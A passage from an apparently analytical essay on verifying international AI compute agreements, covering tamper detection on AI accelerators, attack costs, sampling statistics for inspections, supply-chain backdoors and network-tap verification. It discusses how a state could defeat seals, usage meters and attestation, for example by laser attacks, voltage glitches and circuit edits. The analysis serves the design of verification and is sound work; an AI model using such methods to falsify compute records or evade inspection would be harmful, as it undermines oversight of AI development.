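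Mosavirik and Tajik applied the idea to the back of a 16-nanometre flip-chip processor, removing its cooling parts step by step at several temperatures. Taking off the cooler changed the impedance because the cooler affects the electromagnetic fields around the board, even though it has no electrical connection to the power network.

The attacker will have put the cooler back before an inspector arrives. *BackMon* was designed to detect an attack in progress, when the cooler is missing and the chip can still erase its keys. A carefully refitted cooler might restore the profile almost completely. The attacker can also remove soldered wires before the inspection. Replaced capacitors are a better trace to look for, because the new ones will differ slightly from the originals.

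Changes inside the die are harder to detect. In *Silicon Echoes*, Mosavirik, Khalaj Monfared and colleagues (2023) used impedance to look for altered routing and removed parts of circuits. *ChipletQuake* (2025) extends on-die sensing to packages with several dies on a shared base, like those used in accelerators, and notes that the effect of tampering depends on its size, location and nature. *SenTrojan* (2026), a study of malicious circuits hidden in sensors, likewise states that smaller modifications should disturb the impedance less.

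One cut wire among billions would be a very small modification. According to *Two Countermeasures*, electrical and similar tests can typically detect an added circuit only if it is at least 1/10,000 to 1/1,000 the size of the whole design. For the H100's 80 billion transistors, even the smaller fraction is 8 million transistors, which could be more than the entire usage meter contains. That estimate is from 2015 and methods have improved, but they would have to improve enormously to find a single edit. An attacker who added a switch to turn the meter off might be easier to catch, because *SenTrojan* notes that activating a hidden circuit can itself change the impedance.

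Measuring impedance on an accelerator also presents practical obstacles. Its owner can't load new circuits into it, as he could with an FPGA, so the designer would have to build in the measuring instrument. Mosavirik and colleagues assume that the attacker can't interfere with that instrument, but an owner who controls the firmware might make it report the old profile. An inspector could connect her own instrument to the board instead, but the board's large capacitors would partly mask the die's impedance. Most of the impedance evidence still comes from FPGAs, which O'Gara and colleagues suggest as a starting point for research if AI chip designers do not cooperate.

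### The baseline record

Inspectors are much more likely to notice a small change if they measured the same chip before departure. Suppose manufacturing differences make the height of the impedance peak vary by 2% from chip to chip, but repeated measurements of one chip vary by only 0.1%. An attack that changes the peak by 0.5% would go unnoticed if inspectors could only compare the chip with the average, because the change is a quarter of the normal variation between chips. If they had the chip's own baseline, the change would be about 3.5 times the variation expected between two measurements (0.1% × √2, or 0.14%). If the errors follow a bell curve, only about four in 10,000 untouched chips would differ this much by chance.

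The same reasoning applies to die thickness, solder joint shape and the pattern of the thermal material. In each case, the record lets inspectors discount differences that were present all along. Temperature is an exception, so Mosavirik and Tajik recorded baselines at several temperatures.

Comparing a chip with its design file can reveal an alteration made before the baseline was recorded, such as a swapped cell, which comparing the chip with its own baseline would miss. But real components deviate from their design. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) found that design files could replace a known genuine circuit board as the reference for impedance measurements, provided that the inspector knows the approximate values of the components' parasitic impedance (the small unintended effects that every real component has). A treaty body would do best to compare a few chips with the design soon after manufacture,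 then use baselines to check that the rest have not changed.

The baseline also needs protection. Mosavirik and colleagues store it on the chip that performs the measurement, but the owner being inspected could replace it there, so inspectors have to keep their own copy. The owner has reason to distrust that copy, because a hostile inspector could alter it and then accuse the owner of tampering.

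Both problems have a fairly simple remedy. At departure, the two sides could sign a cryptographic hash of the measurements and each keep a copy, so that neither could change the record without the other noticing. The detailed images could stay in a jointly sealed container, which would also protect the manufacturer's designs. If the owner did not know which of the many recorded features inspectors would check on arrival, he would have to restore them all to hide tampering. The instruments need similar care, because a miscalibrated or doctored microscope could make an unmodified chip look altered.

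### Seals and surface markings

Seals can make simple inspections more informative. If an inspector puts one across the screws that hold the cooler, an attacker who wants to use a laser has to break the seal, replace it or find a way around it. A seal on the crate adds another step. O'Gara and colleagues suggest mounting components so that it is obvious if someone has taken them apart and reassembled them.

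Nuclear inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency checked 25,000 seals in a year, according to a figure in Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. For AI chips, Baker proposes examining random samples for tampering and filming the chips in data centres, in storage and in transit. He adds that states still need to develop secure and affordable ways to verify the hardware.

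Laboratory tests give little reason to trust a seal on its own. Starting in the 1990s, Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested more than 200 types, including some used in nuclear safeguards, and found that practised attackers could defeat them, often within minutes and mostly with simple tools. At five minutes each, one person could defeat the seals on 1,000 accelerators in about 83 hours, and a team of ten could do it in a day. These tests measured how often experts could defeat a seal. The rate of cheating in practice is harder to measure because successful cheats would not appear in any statistics. The team also found that many seals would work much better if inspectors knew which signs of attack to look for.

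Unique surface markings make it harder to replace a seal with a copy. Sandia National Laboratories developed an arms control tag made of reflective particles in clear resin. The particles settle at random, so photographs lit from several angles show a pattern that is very hard to reproduce. The natural texture of a surface can serve the same purpose without a tag.

A marking identifies only the surface it is on. If inspectors photograph only the circuit board, an attacker can put a different processor on it and the board will still match the photographs. The back of the die is a better surface to photograph, because thinning or polishing the silicon would remove the fine grinding marks left by manufacture. This method still needs testing on accelerators. Before transport, inspectors would have to remove the cooler, clean the thermal material off the die without scratching it, then refit and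 seal the cooler themselves.

### Whether wear could reveal hidden use

Transistors slow down slightly as they age. An attacker who lowers a stored count can't easily reverse this aging, so wear might show that a chip has run for longer than its meter records. *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) gives the idea some support by examining how the impedance of recycled and counterfeit chips differs from that of genuine ones. But recycled chips have often been in service for years, while the attacker in the crate scenario wants to hide only sixty hours of use, which would cause less wear.

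Ageing is fastest at the beginning. Engineers often approximate the slowdown with a formula of this kind:

slowdown = k × (hours of use)^0.2

Here k depends on the chip, its voltage and its temperature. Suppose a chip is 2% slower after 1,204 hours than when it was new. The formula gives the following results:

| Declared use | Hidden use | Extra slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 hours | 1.1% |
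| 1,204 hours | 60 hours | 0.02% |
| 1,204 hours | 1,204 hours | 0.3% |

If inspectors could measure the change in speed to within 0.1%, they could detect about 330 hidden hours on the chip that had already run for 1,204 hours. Sixty hidden hours would be far too few to detect. The method would work much better on a supposedly unused chip, although factory testing may already have caused some of the early ageing.

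Real measurements would be less certain than this calculation. A small change in temperature can alter a circuit's speed by more than 0.1%. Part of the ageing reverses when the power is off, so a chip might run slightly faster on arrival than when it left. The attacker could also run the hidden work at a lower voltage and temperature to reduce the wear, though this would sacrifice some performance.

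A designer could cancel many of these errors by placing two identical timing circuits side by side. One would run whenever the chip had power, and the other only during inspections. Temperature affects both in nearly the same way, so the difference between them mostly reflects use. The pair would be a useful second check for months of undeclared work, but it would need calibration for each new manufacturing process. It could not replace a counter that must be accurate to within a few hours.

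### Repairs and other innocent causes

Many of these traces also appear on hardware that nobody has tampered with. Technicians swap failed capacitors, resolder loose parts, and remove coolers to replace old thermal material. They sometimes move a working processor to another board. Vibration during a flight can crack a joint, and heat can separate layers in a package. Disturbed thermal material is therefore weak evidence on its own, even though it may be the only trace of a laser attack.

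The electronic checks can give misleading results too. Nvidia's *SecureAI Attestation Advisory* describes a repair for some GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Diagnostic software can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by burning fuses, after which the GPU continues to work normally. But the repair changes measurements that attestation checks. Driver versions before r550.127.05 do not accept the change, so attestation fails and reports a mismatch. Nvidia states that this is not a security vulnerability and recommends a newer driver.

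Inspectors should use the same verifying software at departure and arrival. Otherwise, a repaired GPU could pass with a new driver at the first site and fail with an old one at the second, although nothing happened to it in between. If the software is the same and the fuses have changed since departure, the repair is no longer an innocent explanation, because the diagnostics that burn the fuses need power and a chip in a crate should have none.

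The owner should therefore report each repair when it happens, keep the old parts and let inspectors take a new baseline before the chip travels again. A disturbed cooler would then need little further investigation if a repair was on record. If none was, inspectors could prioritize that chip for closer examination. The owner could still hide an attack behind a genuine repair, so inspectors should also watch how often repairs occur. If technicians normally remove 3% of coolers in a year, a consignment in which 30% had been removed shortly before shipment would need an explanation.

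## Attack cost per chip and random inspection

Inspectors will not have time to examine every accelerator in a large consignment under a microscope, but they may not need to. A state that falsifies the usage counts of thousands of chips has to hide the tampering on all of them, because inspectors only need to recognise it on one. Ansari argues for this reason that tamper evidence is enough against states. He accepts that a state's laboratory can edit circuits and probe wires, but considers it economically implausible for the laboratory to repeat that work on thousands of chips. The hardware therefore only has to preserve evidence of an attack, which inspectors could find by examining chips, cutting samples open or noticing inconsistencies in the register.

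The argument assumes that each chip needs its own attack, that cheating is useful only with many chips, and that inspecting a sample will expose some of the attacked chips. Most of the numbers in this section are invented to illustrate the reasoning, because nobody has published the cost of such an attack on an AI accelerator.

### Development cost and cost per chip

An attacker pays once to develop a method and then pays again for the work on each chip:

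total cost per chip = development cost ÷ number of chips + work per chip

Suppose development costs $20 million, including the accelerators that the laboratory breaks while practising. The table compares a cheap method with an expensive one.

| Chips altered | Development cost per chip | Total per chip if the work costs $500 | Total per chip if the work costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200,000 | $200,500 | $220,000 |
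| 10,000 | $2,000 | $2,500 | $22,000 |
| 100,000 | $200 | $700 | $20,200 |

Developing the attack accounts for almost all of the cost when the attacker targets only a few chips, but as the number grows, the total comes to depend mostly on the work per chip. A defence that only makes an attack harder to discover therefore does little against a state that plans to use it 100,000 times.

Even the expensive method may be affordable. Altering 10,000 chips at $22,000 each would cost $220 million, while the accelerators themselves would cost $300 million at $30,000 each. A government that wanted the computing badly enough could pay this, so "economically implausible" is too strong on these figures.

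If an hour on an accelerator is worth $3, hiding sixty hours gains the attacker only $180 per chip. He would have to hide about 830 hours per chip to recover a cost of $2,500, and about 7,300 hours, or ten months of continuous running, to recover $22,000. No company would pay that to hide a single period of use. A state might, because an agreement that restricts computing makes hidden hours worth more than the market price. It would also prefer stopping the meter permanently, which it would pay for only once, to lowering a stored count, which it would have to repeat after every period of hidden use.

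Both columns assume that every attempt succeeds. Petrie and Aarne list the success rate among the factors that decide whether a hardware attack can scale, along with the availability of equipment and the time and cost of each modification. If the attack destroys 5% of the chips, a consignment of 10,000 would contain 500 dead accelerators, which would prompt questions from inspectors who normally see 50.

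The assumption that each chip needs its own expensive attack is wrong if the laboratory finds a class break, an attack that works cheaply on every chip of a design. Attacking each chip might then only require connecting a cable and loading altered firmware. The Berlin attack on AMD's processors was close to this, since the researchers could reuse the same $42 of equipment on each chip, with an average wait of less than an hour.

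### How smartcard evaluators rate effort

Smartcard makers have long needed to compare attacks as different as a voltage glitch and a focused ion beam (FIB) edit. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security, test laboratories award points for the time an attack takes and for the expertise, knowledge of the design, number of cards, and equipment it requires. They score discovering the attack and repeating it on a target separately, then add the two scores. A card earns the highest rating only if every practical attack the laboratory finds scores above a set total.

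IOActive's attack on the RP2350's antifuse memory shows how the factors apply. The time and equipment entries come from the firm's estimates, and the others are inferred from how the attack worked.

| Factor | Discovering the attack | Repeating it on a target |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One to two weeks on test chips | One to two days |
| Expertise | Specialists in analysing chip failures | A skilled operator with a written method |
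| Knowledge of the design | How the memory cells work and where they are | The same, but now written down |
| Access | Several chips to destroy | The target chip, which the attack destroys |
| Equipment | A FIB, bought or rented | The same |

A treaty body could use this method to compare accelerator designs, which would be better than calling them "secure" or "insecure", but it would have to change the scoring. A state can buy the equipment, hire the specialists and break as many practice chips as it likes, so several factors that would stop a criminal with a stolen card hardly slow it down, though time is still a real limit. Adding the points for discovery and repetition together also hides the difference between a method that costs $20 million once and one that costs $20,000 every time.

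The smartcard scheme also has no score for the marks an attack leaves, because a thief rarely cares what the card looks like afterwards. A state secretly violating a treaty would want to hide those marks from inspectors, so evaluators would need to score the effort of restoring the chip so that it passes inspection. That effort may exceed the effort of the attack.

### The limit set by the journey

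An attacker may run out of time before money. Suppose the attacker's laboratory has 20 machines, and each takes two days to alter a chip. A five-day journey allows 100 machine-days of work, enough to alter 50 chips if half-finished chips can move between machines, or 40 if they can't.

Altering 10,000 chips in the same five days would take at least 4,000 machines. At $500,000 each, roughly the price of a FIB, they would cost $2 billion, and ordering that many would be hard to keep secret. These obstacles support Ansari's conclusion better than the cost of the work does.

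The hidden computing also takes time. If the attacker runs the chips for sixty hours before lowering their counts, he has two and a half days left for the laboratory work, in which 20 machines can finish at most 25 chips.

Labour limits even the cheaper attacks. Suppose technicians need four hours per accelerator to uncrate it, attach glitching equipment, carry out the attack and remove the traces. Ten thousand accelerators would take 40,000 hours, or about 670 technicians each working five 12-hour shifts. Petrie and Aarne think a state's covert operation might involve hundreds of people with specialised expertise, so an operation of this size is large but conceivable. Any of the technicians could also reveal it to an inspector or a foreign intelligence service.

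These limits don't apply to work done before the crate leaves. The same 20 machines could alter 3,650 chips in a year if the owner could take each chip out of service for two days without inspectors noticing. A count that seems safe in transit may therefore be unsafe if inspectors didn't watch the chips closely beforehand. An attacker who copies an attestation key avoids the limit altogether.

### How many chips a cheat needs

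The number of chips needed for useful cheating depends on how long each one runs. If training achieves 40% of an H100's peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, 10,000 H100s running for sixty hours perform:

10,000 × 60 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ operations

Ansari reports that training BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, took 5.8 × 10²³ operations. He also notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An attacker would need about 116,000 accelerators to reach that threshold in a single sixty-hour diversion. The 50 chips that the laboratory could alter in five days would perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations in the same sixty hours, less than a two-thousandth of the threshold.

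So the assumption holds well for a single short journey. It is weaker for longer hidden use, since 1,000 accelerators running undeclared for a year would exceed 10²⁵ operations. It is also weaker for work that builds on an existing model. According to Ansari, fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training. For a model at the European threshold, 1% is 10²³ operations, which about 1,200 accelerators could perform in sixty hours. More efficient training methods will reduce all these numbers over time.

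The treaty body would therefore have to decide how much hidden computing matters before deciding how many chips to inspect. Baker assumes a serious violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. If the agreement also restricted fine-tuning, inspectors would have to look for far fewer chips.

### The chance of finding an altered chip

Suppose inspectors choose accelerators at random from a consignment. Let f be the share of chips that the owner has altered and d the chance that an inspection recognises an altered chip as altered. A randomly chosen chip then exposes the cheating with a chance of f × d, and fails to do so with a chance of 1 − fd. If the inspectors examine n chips and the results are independent, the chance that all n fail to expose it is (1 − fd)ⁿ. So:

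chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

If the owner has altered 200 chips in a consignment of 10,000, f is 2%. If inspectors recognise half of the altered chips they examine, d is 50% and fd is 1%. With a sample of 300, the chance of missing every altered chip is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of detecting at least one is about 95%. The formula assumes that inspectors return each chip to the pile before picking the next. In practice they would not pick the same chip twice, so their chance of detection would be slightly higher.

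The result depends heavily on d, as the following figures for the same 2% share show.

| Chance of recognising an altered chip (d) | Chance of detection with 300 chips | Sample needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.8% | About 150 |
| 50% | 95% | About 300 |
| 10% | 45% | About 1,500 |
| 1% | 6% | More than the whole consignment |
| 0% | 0% | None is large enough |

If d is 1%, even examining all 10,000 chips would give only an 87% chance. If d is zero, inspectors learn nothing no matter how many chips they examine. Some attacks, such as a brief voltage glitch through spring-loaded contacts, may have a d close to zero.

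Baker uses a similar formula without d, which amounts to assuming that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. He calculates that, for a 90% chance of finding at least one altered chip among 2.5 billion, inspectors would need to examine 580,000 chips a year if 10,000 were altered, or 58,000 if 100,000 were. If inspectors recognised only half of the altered chips they examined, those figures would double. But 2.5 billion is a deliberately high assumption. If there were only 5 million relevant accelerators and 10,000 were altered, about 1,150 inspections would give the same 90% chance, or 2,300 with d at 50%.

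The formula assumes that the results are independent, which is a serious weakness. A d of 50% could mean that each altered chip has an even chance of showing a visible mark, or that inspectors have an even chance of owning an instrument that can detect this attack. In the second case they recognise either every altered chip or none, so a sample of 300 gives about a 50% chance of detection instead of 95%, and a sample of 3,000 would do no better. Using several inspection methods that rely on different physical effects would help more than enlarging the sample.

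Nobody has published a value of d for AI accelerators. A treaty body could measure it by mixing secretly altered chips with untouched ones and asking inspectors to identify the altered ones. A small trial would leave d very uncertain. If inspectors recognised 5 of 10 altered chips, the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 81%, and the chance of detection with a sample of 300 from the consignment above would then be between 68% and 99%. The test chips would also have to be altered as skilfully as a state's laboratory could manage, or the trial would overestimate d.

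The sample has to be random, and the owner will have excuses for chips he does not want examined. Petrie and Aarne point out that a company could alter a few devices and report them as lost. Baker anticipates that a site might claim it has just shipped the chips inspectors ask for, and suggests requiring sites to keep each chip for a minimum period before sending it on. Inspectors should choose chips from the register by identity after the crates are closed, and count a missing chip as having failed inspection. They should give a dead chip at least a physical examination.

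Inspectors have more than one chance to catch an attack that leaves marks. An altered accelerator usually stays altered, so inspectors who miss the evidence in March may find it in November with a better instrument. If each of ten inspections had an independent 30% chance of exposing the cheating, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 97%. However, the hidden training run might have finished long before the cheating was exposed.

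### Wrong accusations

Inspectors will also mistake some untouched chips for altered ones. If they do so 1% of the time, a sample of 300 chips from a consignment with no altered chips will produce three false findings on average. The chance of at least one false finding is 95%, the same as the chance of catching the cheat in the earlier example. A single suspicious chip is therefore very weak evidence that the owner has cheated.

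The number of suspicious chips is somewhat more informative. In the example with 200 altered chips, inspectors would expect to find about six suspicious chips, half of them false positives, compared with three for the honest owner. If they made an accusation only after finding at least six, they would wrongly accuse an honest owner in about 8% of inspections and catch the cheat in only about 55%. A higher threshold would reduce false accusations but miss more cheats.

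A second examination works better than a threshold. Suppose inspectors send each suspicious chip to a laboratory, where a slower test confirms 90% of real alterations and wrongly flags 1% of untouched chips. The average number of false findings falls from three to 0.03, while the chance of catching the cheat falls only from 95% to 93%. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. If an old repair looks like tampering on both tests, the second test won't correct the false finding.

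Even 0.03 false findings per inspection would mean about three wrong accusations in 100 honest consignments, so the two sides need a procedure for disputed cases. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya writes that detection no longer deters an owner who can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, but that the agreement soon collapses if inspectors treat every fault as a violation. He proposes that the parties agree in advance on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either technical error or malice, but he does not specify the steps.

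Cankaya also adopts a rule from cryptography for deciding how much detection is enough. Cheating is deterred when:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

If a state would lose ten times what it hoped to gain if caught, even a 20% chance of detection should deter it. A 95% chance might not deter a state that expected to gain a decisive military advantage and lose only some reputation. False accusations also weaken deterrence, because a government that has seen honest states accused will take an accusation less seriously.

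### Compromise during manufacture

Ansari considers supply-chain compromise a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips. Someone who inserts a backdoor into the design, or at the factory that makes or packages the chips, can compromise an entire production run. Each additional chip then costs practically nothing to compromise, which defeats the economic argument for tamper evidence. Seals, enclosures and baseline records added later would not reveal the backdoor.

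If every chip has the same backdoor, f is 100%, so any chip that inspectors sample at random will contain it. Examining hundreds with the same instrument adds almost nothing, because a backdoor that is invisible in one chip will probably be invisible in the rest. Inspectors would do better to take a few chips apart as completely as possible and compare them with the design, though even that could miss a swap between cells that look identical from the back. A compromise at the packaging stage could affect only the chips bound for a particular customer, and inspectors would then need to sample each customer's chips separately.

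Not every state could do this. Ansari describes TSMC in Taiwan as dominating the manufacture of the most advanced chips, with Samsung and Intel as the only other producers. A country that imports all its accelerators would have to infiltrate one of these companies or a designer such as Nvidia. A country where the chips are designed or made has a much better opportunity, which it could use to understate its own computing or to sabotage a rival's.

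Hardware built specially for a treaty creates further opportunities for attack, because Petrie and Aarne expect that states subject to verification may help to design and manufacture it. A state might steer the design towards an enclosure that a certain type of laser attack can defeat, or towards a component whose circuits influence each other electrically under the right conditions. Petrie and Aarne believe it may be very difficult to protect against such weaknesses with confidence.

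Their main remedies are to publish the design and have outsiders audit it. They also suggest putting the monitoring processor on the same piece of silicon as the accelerator. The factory would then print both from the same set of masks, so nobody could divert accelerators before the monitor was added. Adding the monitor afterwards would be faster but would create another point in the supply chain to guard. Auditing the published design would still not prove that the factory had built the chip to that design.

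### Whether to trust the chip at all

The case for protected hardware is that it makes it possible to check every chip instead of a sample, because a chip should fail to sign if someone has opened its enclosure. Suppose an attacker can open an enclosure and restore it well enough to pass 95% of the time, which would be an impressive result for a laboratory. If he did this to 200 chips, the chance that all of them would pass is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 28,000, so he would almost certainly be caught.

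The calculation again assumes independent failures, and a flaw common to every enclosure's alarm circuit would let all 200 pass. Petrie and Aarne ask only that cheating cost more than it gains for most actors in most circumstances, and don't claim that the enclosures would be unbreakable. They want random physical inspections, intelligence work and incentives for whistleblowers alongside the hardware.

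Petrie and Aarne wanted such systems ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for the late 2020s. But according to Ansari, nobody had fabricated their design or tested it against physical attack as of April 2026.

Baker's combination of sampled inspections and video surveillance can begin with less new technology. He would carry out some of the inspections soon after manufacture and also collect tips from informants. Cameras and informants are valuable because they do not depend on d. An attack that leaves no mark on the chip still requires someone to open a crate, and a camera may record that. If inspections, cameras and informants each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a scheme, together they would have an 88% chance.

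According to Baker, the strongest verification system for each of the three types of nuclear treaty he studied has had no known major failure. But an earlier system for checking that states were not developing nuclear weapons focused on the facilities they had declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. Sampling registered accelerators has the same limitation, because it cannot find chips that were never registered.

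Cankaya proposes checking an accelerator's work through network traffic instead of relying on the accelerator's own records. Simple devices called network taps record the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers and send the inspecting state only cryptographic hashes of it. Inspectors later choose some of those records at random. The owner supplies the underlying data inside an isolated room at its own site, where each side's computers check it independently, partly by rerunning the work. Each side compares the results on processors it made itself, so neither has to trust the other's chips.

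This is a strong defence against most of the attacks in the preceding sections, because an attacker gains nothing by falsifying a usage meter or stealing an attestation key that nobody relies on. He can still practise on a copy of the monitoring system, but during a real attempt he has to defeat every layer at once and make the monitors produce plausible records. Cankaya treats any processor that the relying state did not make itself as untrusted, even after inspection. He doubts that anyone will be able to guarantee tamper detection against a highly capable state soon, if ever.

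Cankaya also aims to add the system to existing data centres within weeks or months, using mostly components already on sale, and considers it politically acceptable only if it costs less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls computing infrastructure that both sides trust enough to re-run each other's work "a tall order". Cankaya's pairs of separately trusted computers are meant to remove that requirement, but his paper is a working draft and he invites specialists to find its mistakes.

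The design also needs far more physical access than a signed report does. Inspectors would have to control who enters the data centre and what they touch, watch the outside perimeter, check the taps' cabling and listen for hidden radio signals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds more generally that physical inspections can often substitute for chip technology that is not ready.

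An accelerator in a crate has no network traffic to record. If someone diverts it to an undeclared site and runs it there, the network taps won't record that use, and they will show nothing unusual when it is later plugged in at its declared destination. Without a trusted meter on the chip, inspectors would have to guard the crate for the whole journey. Sending a few inspectors for five days would add very little to the cost of a shipment of 10,000 accelerators worth $300 million, provided the owner's government agreed to let them travel with it.
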